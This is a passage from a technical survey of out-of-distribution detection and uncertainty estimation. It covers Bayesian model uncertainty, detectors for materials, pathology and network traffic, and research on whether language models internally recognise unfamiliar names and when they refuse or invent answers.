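Bayesian networks and ensembles might seem to escape the objection, since they can separate uncertainty about the right network from ambiguity in the input. With H as the entropy, the usual division is

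H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + model uncertainty

For the four networks in Section 3, the left-hand side is 0.69 for both the blurred photograph and the airplane, but the model uncertainty is zero for the photograph and 0.64 for the airplane.

Li and colleagues object that model uncertainty shrinks as ID data grows, because the plausible networks increasingly agree. With unlimited data, only one plausible network would remain and model uncertainty would be zero everywhere, even though OOD inputs would still exist. They tested this by classifying airplanes, dogs and trucks with a Bayesian output layer on fixed ResNet-18 features. As the training set grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single network.

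The effect can be calculated for a linear model that predicts a number from two inputs, when both inputs follow standard normal distributions and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With n examples, the standard deviation of the model's uncertainty about its prediction for the pair (1, 1000) is about 1,000/√n. This is 32 for 1,000 examples and 0.1 for 100 million, although the pair is extremely far from nearly all the data in both cases. But if the second input were zero in every example, the data could not determine its weight, so adding more examples of this kind would not shrink the uncertainty.

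Whether model uncertainty vanishes therefore depends on what the model assumes before it receives any data, as *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) had already argued. In the paper's simplest example, only two functions are possible, and they differ at every input. Once the data identify the right one, no uncertainty remains for any input, however unfamiliar.

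Their contrasting example is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. With the common kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²))

the correlation fades with distance, so a training example reduces uncertainty mainly in its own neighbourhood. Strictly, even this model would lose its uncertainty if unlimited data filled an interval, because its functions are so smooth that their values there determine them everywhere. The kernel exp(−|x − x′|/l), which allows rougher functions, does not have this problem. At a distance d outside the interval, the variance stays at 1 − exp(−2d/l) of its original value, or 86% when d equals l, however much data the interval contains.

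Li and colleagues' claim thus holds for their test model, which has few enough weights for the data to determine them, but not for every Bayesian model. Neural networks may still be closer to Li and colleagues' description than to the favourable kernels. Very wide networks behave like Gaussian processes, and D'Angelo and Henning found that common designs produce kernels whose uncertainty does not reflect where the training data lie. Their results for smaller networks were consistent with this. D'Angelo and Henning also expect a trade-off, because assumptions that help a network generalise can make it more certain about OOD inputs.

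Many researchers nevertheless use OOD detection to evaluate estimates of model uncertainty. *probly* (2026) calls it a standard test, on the assumption that proper model uncertainty should be systematically higher for OOD inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) warns that AUROC depends on the kind of shift in the test as well as the quality of the uncertainty measure. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the model uncertainty defined above separated the groups most reliably. A measure based only on the top label did worse because it is zero whenever the plausible networks agree on that label.

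*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues but does not claim to resolve their objection. Its method, CreWare, gives each input a set of plausible probability distributions and measures how much their entropies differ. Unlike an ensemble, it compares the input's features with those of the training data and widens the set when the two differ. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, CreWare had an AUROC of 0.931 on CIFAR-100 and 0.980 on house numbers, compared with 0.918 and 0.972 for the best of the similar methods tested. This comparison of features addresses the complaint that model uncertainty concerns only labels, but it makes the method depend on the features. If a network gives dogs the same features as cats, the set for a dog will be as narrow as for a cat.

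## Detectors in pathology, materials science and other fields, 2023 to 2026

Researchers developed most post-hoc detectors using photographs and image classifiers. Results in other fields have varied widely. Similar scores separate healthy lung tissue from cancer well but do little better than chance on crystals.

### Graph networks that predict material properties

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 post-hoc detectors on graph neural networks, which treat a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours and predict one of its properties. These networks output a number instead of a class, so they have no class logits and their features need not form clusters. Materials scientists use them to choose candidates for expensive simulations and experiments. Many candidates differ from the training data because the aim is to find new materials. In an earlier benchmark, errors were up to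 five times as large on unfamiliar crystal structures.

The tests covered four network designs and five properties. Yu and colleagues divided each dataset in 15 ways, six based on composition (whether the material is an oxide, for example) and nine on structure (such as whether its crystals are cubic). The larger group supplied the training data and the smaller one served as OOD. After dropping combinations with too few OOD materials, they had 264 settings, and they trained the networks three times. These are some of the average AUROCs:

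| Detector | Mean AUROC | Settings above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the nearest training example | 0.531 | 13.5% |
| Normalising flow on the features | 0.520 | 9.0% |
| A version of the Mahalanobis distance | 0.513 | 8.5% |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 20) | 0.512 | 10.4% |
| ViM, residual only | 0.509 | 8.5% |
| Length of the feature vector | 0.500 | 6.1% |

Cosine similarity was the best of the 15 detectors, but no detector's median was more than 0.01 from guessing. The way the data was split does not seem to explain this. With three other splits for two of the properties, the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours stayed within about 0.05 of guessing.

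### Missing from the features, or missed by the detector?

To find out why the detectors failed, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, on labelled ID and OOD features, much like the oracle for ImageNet in Section 9. They then sorted the five properties by two cutoffs:

- If the probe's average AUROC is below 0.55, the signal is missing from the features.
- If it is at least 0.55 and exceeds the average of the 15 detectors by at least 0.05, the signal is present but the detectors miss it.
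- If it is at least 0.55 but exceeds that average by less than 0.05, the case is mixed.

| Property | Probe | Average of 15 detectors | Cosine similarity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | present but missed |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | present but missed |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | missing |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | missing |
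| Phonon (vibration) frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | missing |

The "present but missed" verdicts depend on comparing the probe with the average detector. The probe beats cosine similarity alone by only 0.03 for refractive index and 0.04 for shear modulus, so both verdicts become mixed under that stricter comparison.

The results also vary widely between settings, which the averages don't show. Yu and colleagues shuffled the ID and OOD labels 100 times to measure how well a probe could do by chance. The probe scored higher with the real labels than with any shuffle in 16 of the 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of the 60 for shear modulus. If it scored 0.85 in those settings and 0.50 in the rest, its average would be about 0.60, as in the table. In one group of settings, the probe scored 0.7 or more while cosine similarity stayed near 0.5 to 0.6. A better detector should be possible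 in those settings, regardless of the overall conclusion for the property.

Yu and colleagues offer a physical explanation. Refractive index depends strongly on composition, so a network that predicts it has to record composition. Bulk modulus, the resistance to compression, may depend on coarser quantities such as density and average bond stiffness. This explanation is plausible for those two properties, but shear modulus also measures stiffness, and it falls in the same group as refractive index.

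A complete lack of signal for bulk modulus would also be odd, because halides such as table salt are mostly soft and carbides are mostly stiff. Features that predict bulk modulus well should therefore at least partly separate either group from other materials. Yet even a small neural network used as a probe never exceeded 0.629 on the last three properties. Perhaps the networks predicted some of these materials poorly, or the probes missed information that the features contained. The input does contain the information, since a chemical formula shows whether a material contains carbon. Yu and colleagues suggest running detectors directly on descriptions of composition and structure.

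Detection improved where the network's predictions got worse. In 153 of the 264 settings, the average error was larger on OOD materials than on ID ones. Among these, the AUROC of cosine similarity rose by about 0.18 with each doubling of the ratio of OOD to ID error. In the other 111 settings, the network predicted OOD materials at least as accurately as ID ones, so a user concerned only with accuracy would have little reason to reject them.

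### Healthy tissue in a cancer classifier

Detection works much better in TRUECAM, a pathology system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on digitised slides. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the system and describe it in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*. If someone submits a slide of healthy tissue by mistake, an ordinary classifier still names one of the two cancers. Zhang and colleagues used 218 slides of normal tissue taken from near tumours as OOD data.

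TRUECAM works in four steps:

1. Train a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a network that limits the size of its weights and ends in an approximate Gaussian process (Section 9) instead of an ordinary output layer.
2. Cut each slide into tiles and discard the ambiguous ones. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues sorted the training tiles into three clusters, dropped the one that neither cancer dominated, which held two-thirds of the tiles, and retrained the network.
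3. Compute an OOD score for the slide, and send it to a pathologist if the score is too high.
4. For the remaining slides, use conformal prediction (Section 2) to output one cancer type or both.

The first step should keep unfamiliar images from getting the same features as familiar ones, as happened with the dogs in Section 9. For any two images x₁ and x₂ with features h(x₁) and h(x₂), Zhang and colleagues want

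L₁ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

with L₁ above zero. But limiting the weights only guarantees the right-hand inequality, which would hold even if the network gave every image the same features. The left-hand one, which is the one that matters for detection, needs further conditions on the network's design.

With Inception-v3, an ordinary image network, the best OOD score was one minus the average top probability over the tiles. Its AUROC was 0.960, against 0.910 for the Gaussian process uncertainty. This score may do well here because the OOD input, healthy tissue, shows signs of neither cancer, so the classifier gives neither one a high probability. With UNI and CONCH, two large pretrained pathology models, the Gaussian process uncertainty was the better score, with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.993.

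### What the guarantee promises

TRUECAM's last step guarantees how often, on average, a patient's result includes the correct cancer type. It takes 100 patients with known diagnoses and computes, for each, one minus the probability the network assigned to the correct type. For a target of 95%, the threshold is the 96th smallest of these values. A new patient's result includes every cancer type whose probability is at least one minus the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, this cutoff is 30%, so a patient with probabilities of 80% and 20% gets one diagnosis, while a patient with 60% and 40% gets both and a pathologist has to decide.

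As with any conformal method, the 95% guarantee holds on average only if new patients come from the same source as the 100 calibration patients (roughly what statisticians call exchangeability). It holds even if the network is poor, but it doesn't mean that 95% of single diagnoses are right, because results that list both cancers are always correct and count toward the 95%. Of 89 test patients, the original network misdiagnosed 14. With TRUECAM, fewer than four got a wrong diagnosis and about 15 got no definite diagnosis.

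Healthy slides violate the assumption. When Zhang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of cancer and healthy slides and switched off the OOD filter, coverage, the share of results that include the correct answer, fell from 95% to 47.7%. A drop of about half is expected, because half the slides had no correct answer on the list. A filter that caught 98% of the healthy slides raised coverage to 93.1% but also rejected 13.1% of the valid cancer slides.

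To close the remaining gap, TRUECAM uses conformal risk control, which lists both cancers more often until coverage on a mixture of cancer and healthy slides returns to 95%. Coverage stayed close to the target at every mixture tested. If healthy slides always count as errors, as the 47.7% suggests, the method can compensate only by raising coverage on cancer slides towards 100%, so it would fail once more than 5% of the accepted slides were healthy. It also needs calibration data that includes the kind of OOD slides that will occur in use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold chosen in testing may not work on unexpected OOD data, and they have not yet tested TRUECAM with pathologists handling the referred cases.

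### The price of rejecting more

TRUECAM's 13.1% applies to a single threshold. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (2025), Meiri, Dubin and colleagues measured how this figure changes with the share of inputs that a detector rejects. They used two networks that classified internet traffic from the size and direction of 100 packets. One separated malware from harmless traffic, and the other recognised eight kinds of harmless traffic. Adding traffic from unknown classes lowered the first network's accuracy from 98% to 73% and the second's from 94% to 74%.

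They then added ODIN (Section 3) or GradBP, which computes the gradient that one further training step would produce and rejects the input if that gradient is large. In the table, "caught" is the share of unknown traffic rejected, "lost" is the share of known traffic rejected, and accuracy refers to the traffic that remains:

| Task | Total rejected | ODIN: caught / lost | ODIN: accuracy | GradBP: caught / lost | GradBP: accuracy |
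|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 10% | 31% / 3% | 79% | 30% / 3% | 79% |
| Malware | 30% | 66% / 18% | 87% | 82% / 12% | 93% |
| Malware | 50% | 75% / 41% | 87% | 98% / 33% | 99% |
| Eight kinds | 10% | 21% / 7% | 79% | 20% / 7% | 78% |
| Eight kinds | 30% | 70% / 20% | 90% | 59% / 22% | 87% |
| Eight kinds | 50% | 92% / 39% | 96% | 84% / 41% | 93% |

At a rejection rate of 10%, the two detectors perform almost equally. At higher rates, GradBP is better on malware and ODIN is better on the other task, so a comparison at one threshold could miss the difference. On malware, raising the rate from 30% to 50% does not improve ODIN's accuracy and more than doubles the known traffic it wrongly rejects. Meiri and colleagues' summary that raising the rate from 10% to 30% adds less than 10% in false rejections is correct only for GradBP on malware. In the other three cases, false rejections rose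 by 13 to 15 percentage points.

Judging by the malware figures, about a quarter of the test traffic was unknown. If only 1% were unknown, GradBP's threshold from the 30% row would reject about 13% of all traffic, and only about 6% of the rejected traffic would be unknown. The remaining errors can also be the most harmful. In one comparison, ODIN missed 661 unknown flows, and the classifier labelled 659 of them harmless.

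Detectors developed for photographs can work on network traffic, but not reliably. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026), at a threshold that accepted 95% of known traffic, a detector based on the distance to the nearest class prototype accepted 34% of traffic from unknown applications, compared with 61% for the MSP. Their AUROCs differed by no more than the variation between training runs. Removing the training terms that shape distances between examples lowered the prototype detector's acceptance of unknown traffic to 25%, and networks that separated the known classes more clearly tended to be worse at rejecting unknown ones. In *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (2026), classifier confidence partly separated known from unknown services on Tor but hardly at all on FreeNet, where unknown services behaved much like known ones.

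### Catching errors instead of novelty

A classifier can be right about some new inputs and wrong about some familiar ones (Section 1), so ordinary OOD tests don't suit a user who mainly wants to catch errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* points out that these tests give a detector a higher score for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

A risk-coverage curve measures error detection directly. The user ranks all inputs by confidence and accepts only the most confident ones. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. (Coverage has a different meaning in conformal prediction.) The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all thresholds, so lower is better.

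Suppose a classifier ranks five inputs from most to least confident, and its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. As it accepts one more input at a time, the risk is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which gives an AURC of about 0.20. If both errors were ranked last, the AURC would be 0.13. The difference of 0.07, called the excess AURC, comes from the ranking alone. The 0.13 would fall only if the classifier made fewer errors.

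The paper compared confidence scores from four research fields in this way, and none beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of conditions. When a vision transformer trained on the broad categories of CIFAR-100 was tested on new kinds of object within those categories, the MSP had an AURC of 0.070 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.158 (lower is better). The Mahalanobis distance did better only when the classes were entirely new. In the standard CIFAR-100 test with CIFAR-10 as the new classes, its AURC was 0.219, compared with 0.238 for the MSP.

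Part of the MSP's poor reputation may come from rounding. Computers usually store numbers at 32-bit precision, at which many very high probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the transformer's AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.949 to 0.859. Calculating the softmax at 64-bit precision avoids nearly all of this loss.

Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on materials. Rejecting the materials that a detector rated least familiar removed more large errors than rejecting materials at random, but the improvement was only 14% to 37% of what a perfect ranking of the errors would have achieved.

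### Adding the features back to the MSP

OOD detectors might add something to the MSP even if they rank errors worse than it does. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that the MSP reduces all the features to one number. For any given image, a tiny change in the features affects the MSP most along one direction. In a network with 768 features, tiny changes along the 767 directions perpendicular to it leave the MSP unchanged. Shin and Kim found that feature distances mostly measure how well the image fits a class, which the MSP already reflects. The useful addition was the residual, which ViM also uses (Section 5).

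Their method, CANARY, requires no retraining:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and take the rest of a new image's feature vector as its residual.
2. Measure the distance from this residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the MSP into percentiles, s_r and s_m, by comparison with correctly classified validation images. Higher means more typical or more confident.
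4. Combine them as S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r, with w chosen on ordinary validation images.

The best w was between 0.70 and 0.95, which gives the MSP most of the weight. With w at 0.9, an image at the 50th percentile for both MSP and residual scores −0.69. An image at the 55th percentile for MSP but the 2nd for residual scores −0.93, so CANARY treats it as less reliable despite its higher MSP.

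Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks under 77 conditions each, which makes 385 in all. CANARY matched or improved the MSP's excess AURC in 382 of them and its AUROC in 379, and its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. The gains were mostly small too. The AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, averaged over the 77 conditions:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
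|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| ViM | 0.707 | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |

CANARY helped most where the MSP was weakest. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning gained 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points, and the version with the less reliable MSP gained more. The count of 382 is weaker evidence than it seems, because 75 of the 77 conditions are artificial corruptions of the same photographs (15 types at five strengths). The other two use unusual photographs and artistic renditions of known classes, and gains there tended to be larger. None of the conditions includes unknown classes, so the results don't show whether CANARY can detect them. CANARY also misses an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class, because neither its MSP nor its residual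 is unusual.

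## Whether language models recognise what they have not learned, 2022 to 2026

A cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label for an image of an airplane, but a language model asked about an obscure footballer could give the correct answer if it had learned it. The question may also look just like thousands of others in the training text, so a detector for language models has to detect that the model has not learned the answer, even when the input looks ordinary.

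### What "outside the training data" means for text

Section 1 defined the support as everything the training distribution can produce at all. For a language model, this definition excludes almost nothing. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability it gives to a string is

p(string) = p(token 1) · p(token 2 | token 1) · p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) · …

Each token's probability comes from a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero, so a language model gives every string some probability, including invented names and false statements. A low probability doesn't show that a statement is false, because even a true sentence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ if it consists of ten tokens with a probability of 1% each. When a language model is treated as a store of facts, "outside the training data" has to mean that a fact was absent from the training text or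 too rare for the model to learn.

Outsiders can seldom check what a language model was trained on, because most developers do not publish their training data. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, used Pythia, a family of models trained only on a public collection of text called The Pile. They searched The Pile for real names and for invented names with a similar background. Depending on the kind of fact studied, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name between zero and two times. Even an invented name may therefore appear in the training text. The counts also cover only names, and a text could mention a cyclist a thousand times without giving the cyclist's birthplace.

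### Predicting whether an answer will be right

One early approach was to train a model to predict its own success. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. They then gave it an extra output and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the share of its answers that were correct. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was 67%.

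The table shows results for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The AUROCs compare questions that the model usually answers correctly with the rest:

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
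| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor worked well on new trivia questions but, except on arithmetic, much less well on other kinds of question. It did respond sensibly to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the prediction rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

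A model could also predict its own success well by learning which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of 12 billion parameters, A and B, trained on different texts. On questions that only A answered correctly, the average predicted probability of a correct answer was 46% for A and 41% for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 41% for A and 48% for B. Each model's predictions therefore slightly reflected its own knowledge.

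They also trained each model to predict the other's success. B predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.872, and A predicted B's with 0.846. Both predicted A's success with an AUROC of 0.863. The predictions thus seem to depend mostly on the difficulty of the question, which both models can learn to estimate.

In the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which is similar to the extra "unknown" class of Section 2. Accuracy fell considerably, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

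### Internal directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that the model had already formed, without training it to make predictions. They studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, as follows:

1. Ask the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. Count a name as known if the model gets at least two facts right, and as unknown if it gets them all wrong. Drop the rest.
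2. Record the activations at the last token of each name. Decompose them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.
3. For each direction, subtract the share of unknown names on which it is active from the share of known names on which it is active. A large positive difference marks a "known" direction and a large negative one an "unknown" direction.
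4. Choose the directions that separate the names best in the worst of the four categories.

The best directions came from the middle layers. The "known" direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the training data ended, the "unknown" direction was also active more often.

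To find out whether these directions affect what the model writes, Ferrando and colleagues added one of them to the activations as the model processed a question:

x_new = x + α · d

where x is the activation vector, d the direction and α the strength. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters. With the "unknown" direction added, it refused to answer almost all of them. It also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

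Part of the effect comes from attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Some heads retrieve facts from the position of the name, and they attend less to that position when the name is unknown. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for known names. The researchers found both directions using the base model, before the chat training that teaches it to refuse. Chat training therefore probably builds on an existing signal.

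The interventions were strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the typical activation vector. The tests therefore show that the directions can change an answer, but not how much they contribute to answers produced without intervention. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of internal features that promote refusal is active by default for any user request, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. This suppression lets the model answer "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, because nothing suppresses the refusal. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random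 sport. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, so the circuit is only part of the explanation.

### Famous, obscure and invented names in Bielik

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared how familiarity and factual accuracy grow as models get larger, which neither earlier experiment had done. It measured both on the same names, using four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians) had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that look like ordinary Polish names. The prompt asked, in Polish, for one sentence saying who or what the name was.

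Brzezinka recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. One detector was a linear probe, as in Section 10, fitted to the activations of famous and invented names. The other needed no training and measured how widely activity was spread over the neurons of a layer. If a_i is the activation of neuron i, then

p_i = a_i² / Σ_j a_j²

is its share of the activity, and the inverse participation ratio is

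IPR = Σ_i p_i²

One divided by the IPR is the effective number of active neurons. If four neurons have equal shares, the IPR is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, the IPR is 0.94 and the effective number is about 1.06. Brzezinka expected recall of a known entity to concentrate activity in fewer neurons. The study also used the entropy of the shares, and the table gives whichever of these two dispersion measures did better, at its best layer. All figures are for athletes:

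| Parameters | Famous vs invented, dispersion | Famous vs invented, probe | Famous vs obscure, dispersion | Obscure vs invented, dispersion | Famous athletes with five correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 of 42 |

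In the other three domains, dispersion separated famous from invented names with AUROCs between 0.946 and 1.000. Dispersion therefore revealed familiarity almost perfectly even in the smallest model, which did not give five correct answers about any famous athlete. Distinguishing famous from invented names may be too easy a test to show whether familiarity itself improves with model size.

### Could the detector be reading something else?

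Name length cannot explain the main result. The invented athletes' names were slightly longer than the famous ones, and token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.68 with the tokenizer of the two smaller models and 0.61 with that of the two larger models. But for writers and musicians, token count performed at about chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.51, while dispersion still reached at least 0.946.

An invented name might also stand out because its spelling is odd. Comparing famous with obscure athletes avoids this problem because both groups are real. Dispersion separated them at least as well. Obscure and invented names should be equally unfamiliar, so a pure measure of familiarity would separate them with an AUROC of about 0.5. The measured values of 0.70 to 0.82 suggest that the activations also reflect something else about the invented names, or that the models had learned a little about some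 of the obscure athletes.

Choosing the best layer also inflates these scores. The largest model has 50 layers, so two measures give 100 chances of a good result with only 84 names. To check how much luck could contribute, Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and picked the best layer and measure again each time. The best score exceeded about 0.71 in only 5% of the shuffles and never reached the real result. Brzezinka also chose the layer and measure using half of the names and tested them on the other half, and dispersion still averaged between 0.93 and 0.97. The small samples matter more for comparisons between models, where a difference of less than about 0.05 means little. A lucky choice of layer could also explain the smallest model's score of 0.699 for telling obscure names from invented ones.

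A probe fitted to one domain usually worked on the others, with average AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. The worst result was 0.637, for a probe fitted to cities and tested on athletes, partly because the questions about cities began with "what is" instead of "who is". When questions about cities and writers used the same neutral wording, a probe fitted to writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly. Probes fitted to cities still did worse on writers, at about 0.82 in the two larger models, so wording was not the only cause.

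Brzezinka ran the same test on two sizes of Gemma 4, a newer Google family without a Polish focus, to check that the result was not peculiar to Bielik. Dispersion separated famous from invented names with average AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.91. The scores were lowest for athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland, as one would expect if the detector measures how familiar a name is to the particular model rather than how famous the researcher considers it.

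A larger follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones. The real names covered ten bands of popularity, measured by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the model's activations separated real from invented names with AUROCs between 0.859 and 0.934. A classifier that used only spelling reached 0.786, so using the activations improved on it by between 0.07 and 0.15. Many of the real names were obscure, which made this test harder than separating famous names from invented ones.

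The same caution applies to the probes that Srinivas and colleagues fitted to Pythia. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probes generally separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90. A language model wrote the invented names, so the probes may partly have learned its spelling patterns, although the researchers asked it for names with similar backgrounds.

The best evidence that such signals reflect training comes from two pairs of models in the follow-up. PLLuM-12B is a version of Mistral NeMo trained further on Polish text. The rank correlation between a real name's probe score and its page views was 0.10 in Mistral NeMo and 0.28 in PLLuM-12B. It was 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in its Polish version. Both models in each pair were tested on the same names with the same spelling.

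### A familiar name without the facts

A language model can answer a question wrongly, instead of refusing, because it recognises a name. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, it named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. It had apparently learned who Karpathy is but not which papers he wrote. The Anthropic researchers found that some of the "known answer" features were weakly active and suppressed the refusal. When they strongly inhibited these features, the model eventually refused.

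Bielik's smaller models made similar mistakes. They often identified a famous athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Brzezinka had each model write five answers per name and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge them. The table counts only names for which all five answers were judged correct. These counts somewhat understate accuracy, because under this strict standard the judge could fail an answer cut short by the length limit. A more lenient standard, which allowed harmless omissions and cut-off answers, raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33 of 42, but the trend was the same. The same judge produced both sets of counts, so any gaps in its knowledge of Polish sport would affect both.

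If a perfect familiarity detector limited the 11-billion-parameter model to questions about famous athletes, the model would still give at least one wrong answer in five for 23 of the 42 athletes under the strict standard. The smallest model would do so for all 42.

Brzezinka also tested whether the activations could predict which famous athletes a model would describe correctly, with inconsistent results. The probe reached 0.93 for the 11-billion-parameter model, but only nine athletes had any wrong answers under the lenient standard. The probe reached only 0.58 in the test that divided the athletes most evenly, which used the smallest model and required three correct answers out of five. Dispersion reached about 0.7 in both cases, which could easily be chance with so few names and so many layers.

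Familiarity is more useful when the names range from obscure to famous. In the follow-up, the largest Bielik model gave correct answers 6% of the time for the least popular band of names and 68% of the time for the most popular. The familiarity probe could therefore predict which names the model would mostly get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.764. It kept some predictive value after Brzezinka accounted for page views and domain. Such a detector can send questions about obscure people to a search engine, but it helps much less with errors about famous ones.

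The gap was clearest in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The probe separated real from invented Polish names with an AUROC of 0.859, but the model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real names. It had evidently learned something that distinguishes real names from invented ones, but hardly any facts about the people and places they refer to.

Ferrando and colleagues had already treated the two questions separately. In a first-generation Gemma chat model, they searched the activations just before the answer began for a direction that separated correct answers from wrong ones. The best direction also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far below the figures for telling famous names from invented ones.

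### Two refusals in 2,520 answers

Familiarity also has little effect on an answer if the model almost never refuses. Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers from the four Bielik models about all 126 famous, obscure and invented athletes. The request for a single sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it did not rule them out, because the larger Gemma 4 model did refuse with the same prompt. It refused in all five attempts for 28 of the obscure athletes and 24 of the invented ones, compared with 7 of the famous ones.

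In the later study, Brzezinka changed this behaviour by steering Gemma's activations along a direction, the difference between the average activations for famous athletes and for obscure and invented ones. Pushing the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" lowered refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies instead. Random directions of the same strength produced no refusals and often turned the output into nonsense. But Brzezinka applied the steering throughout the answer and tested the direction on the same athletes used to find it, so its effect may be larger than that of the model's ordinary familiarity signal.

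Gemma's refusal rate also depended on the subject. It was between 52% and 64% for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% for real cities. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers without refusing, even though a probe could separate real from invented names in all three. The lack of refusals was probably due to how their developers had trained them to respond.

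## Why language models answer anyway, and which output signals help, 2022 to 2026

The Bielik models refused only twice in 2,520 answers, although their activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Most users can't read a model's activations, but they can see its answers and sometimes the probability of each token. Researchers have built detectors from this output and from the model's last layer. These detectors estimate whether an answer is wrong, so AUROC here measures how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones, as it did for CANARY in Section 10.

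### Why fluent errors can have low perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable an answer is under the model that wrote it. For an answer of T tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log p(token t | question and earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 2 means the tokens had a typical probability of one half. Lower values count as more confident, and dividing by T keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they are long.

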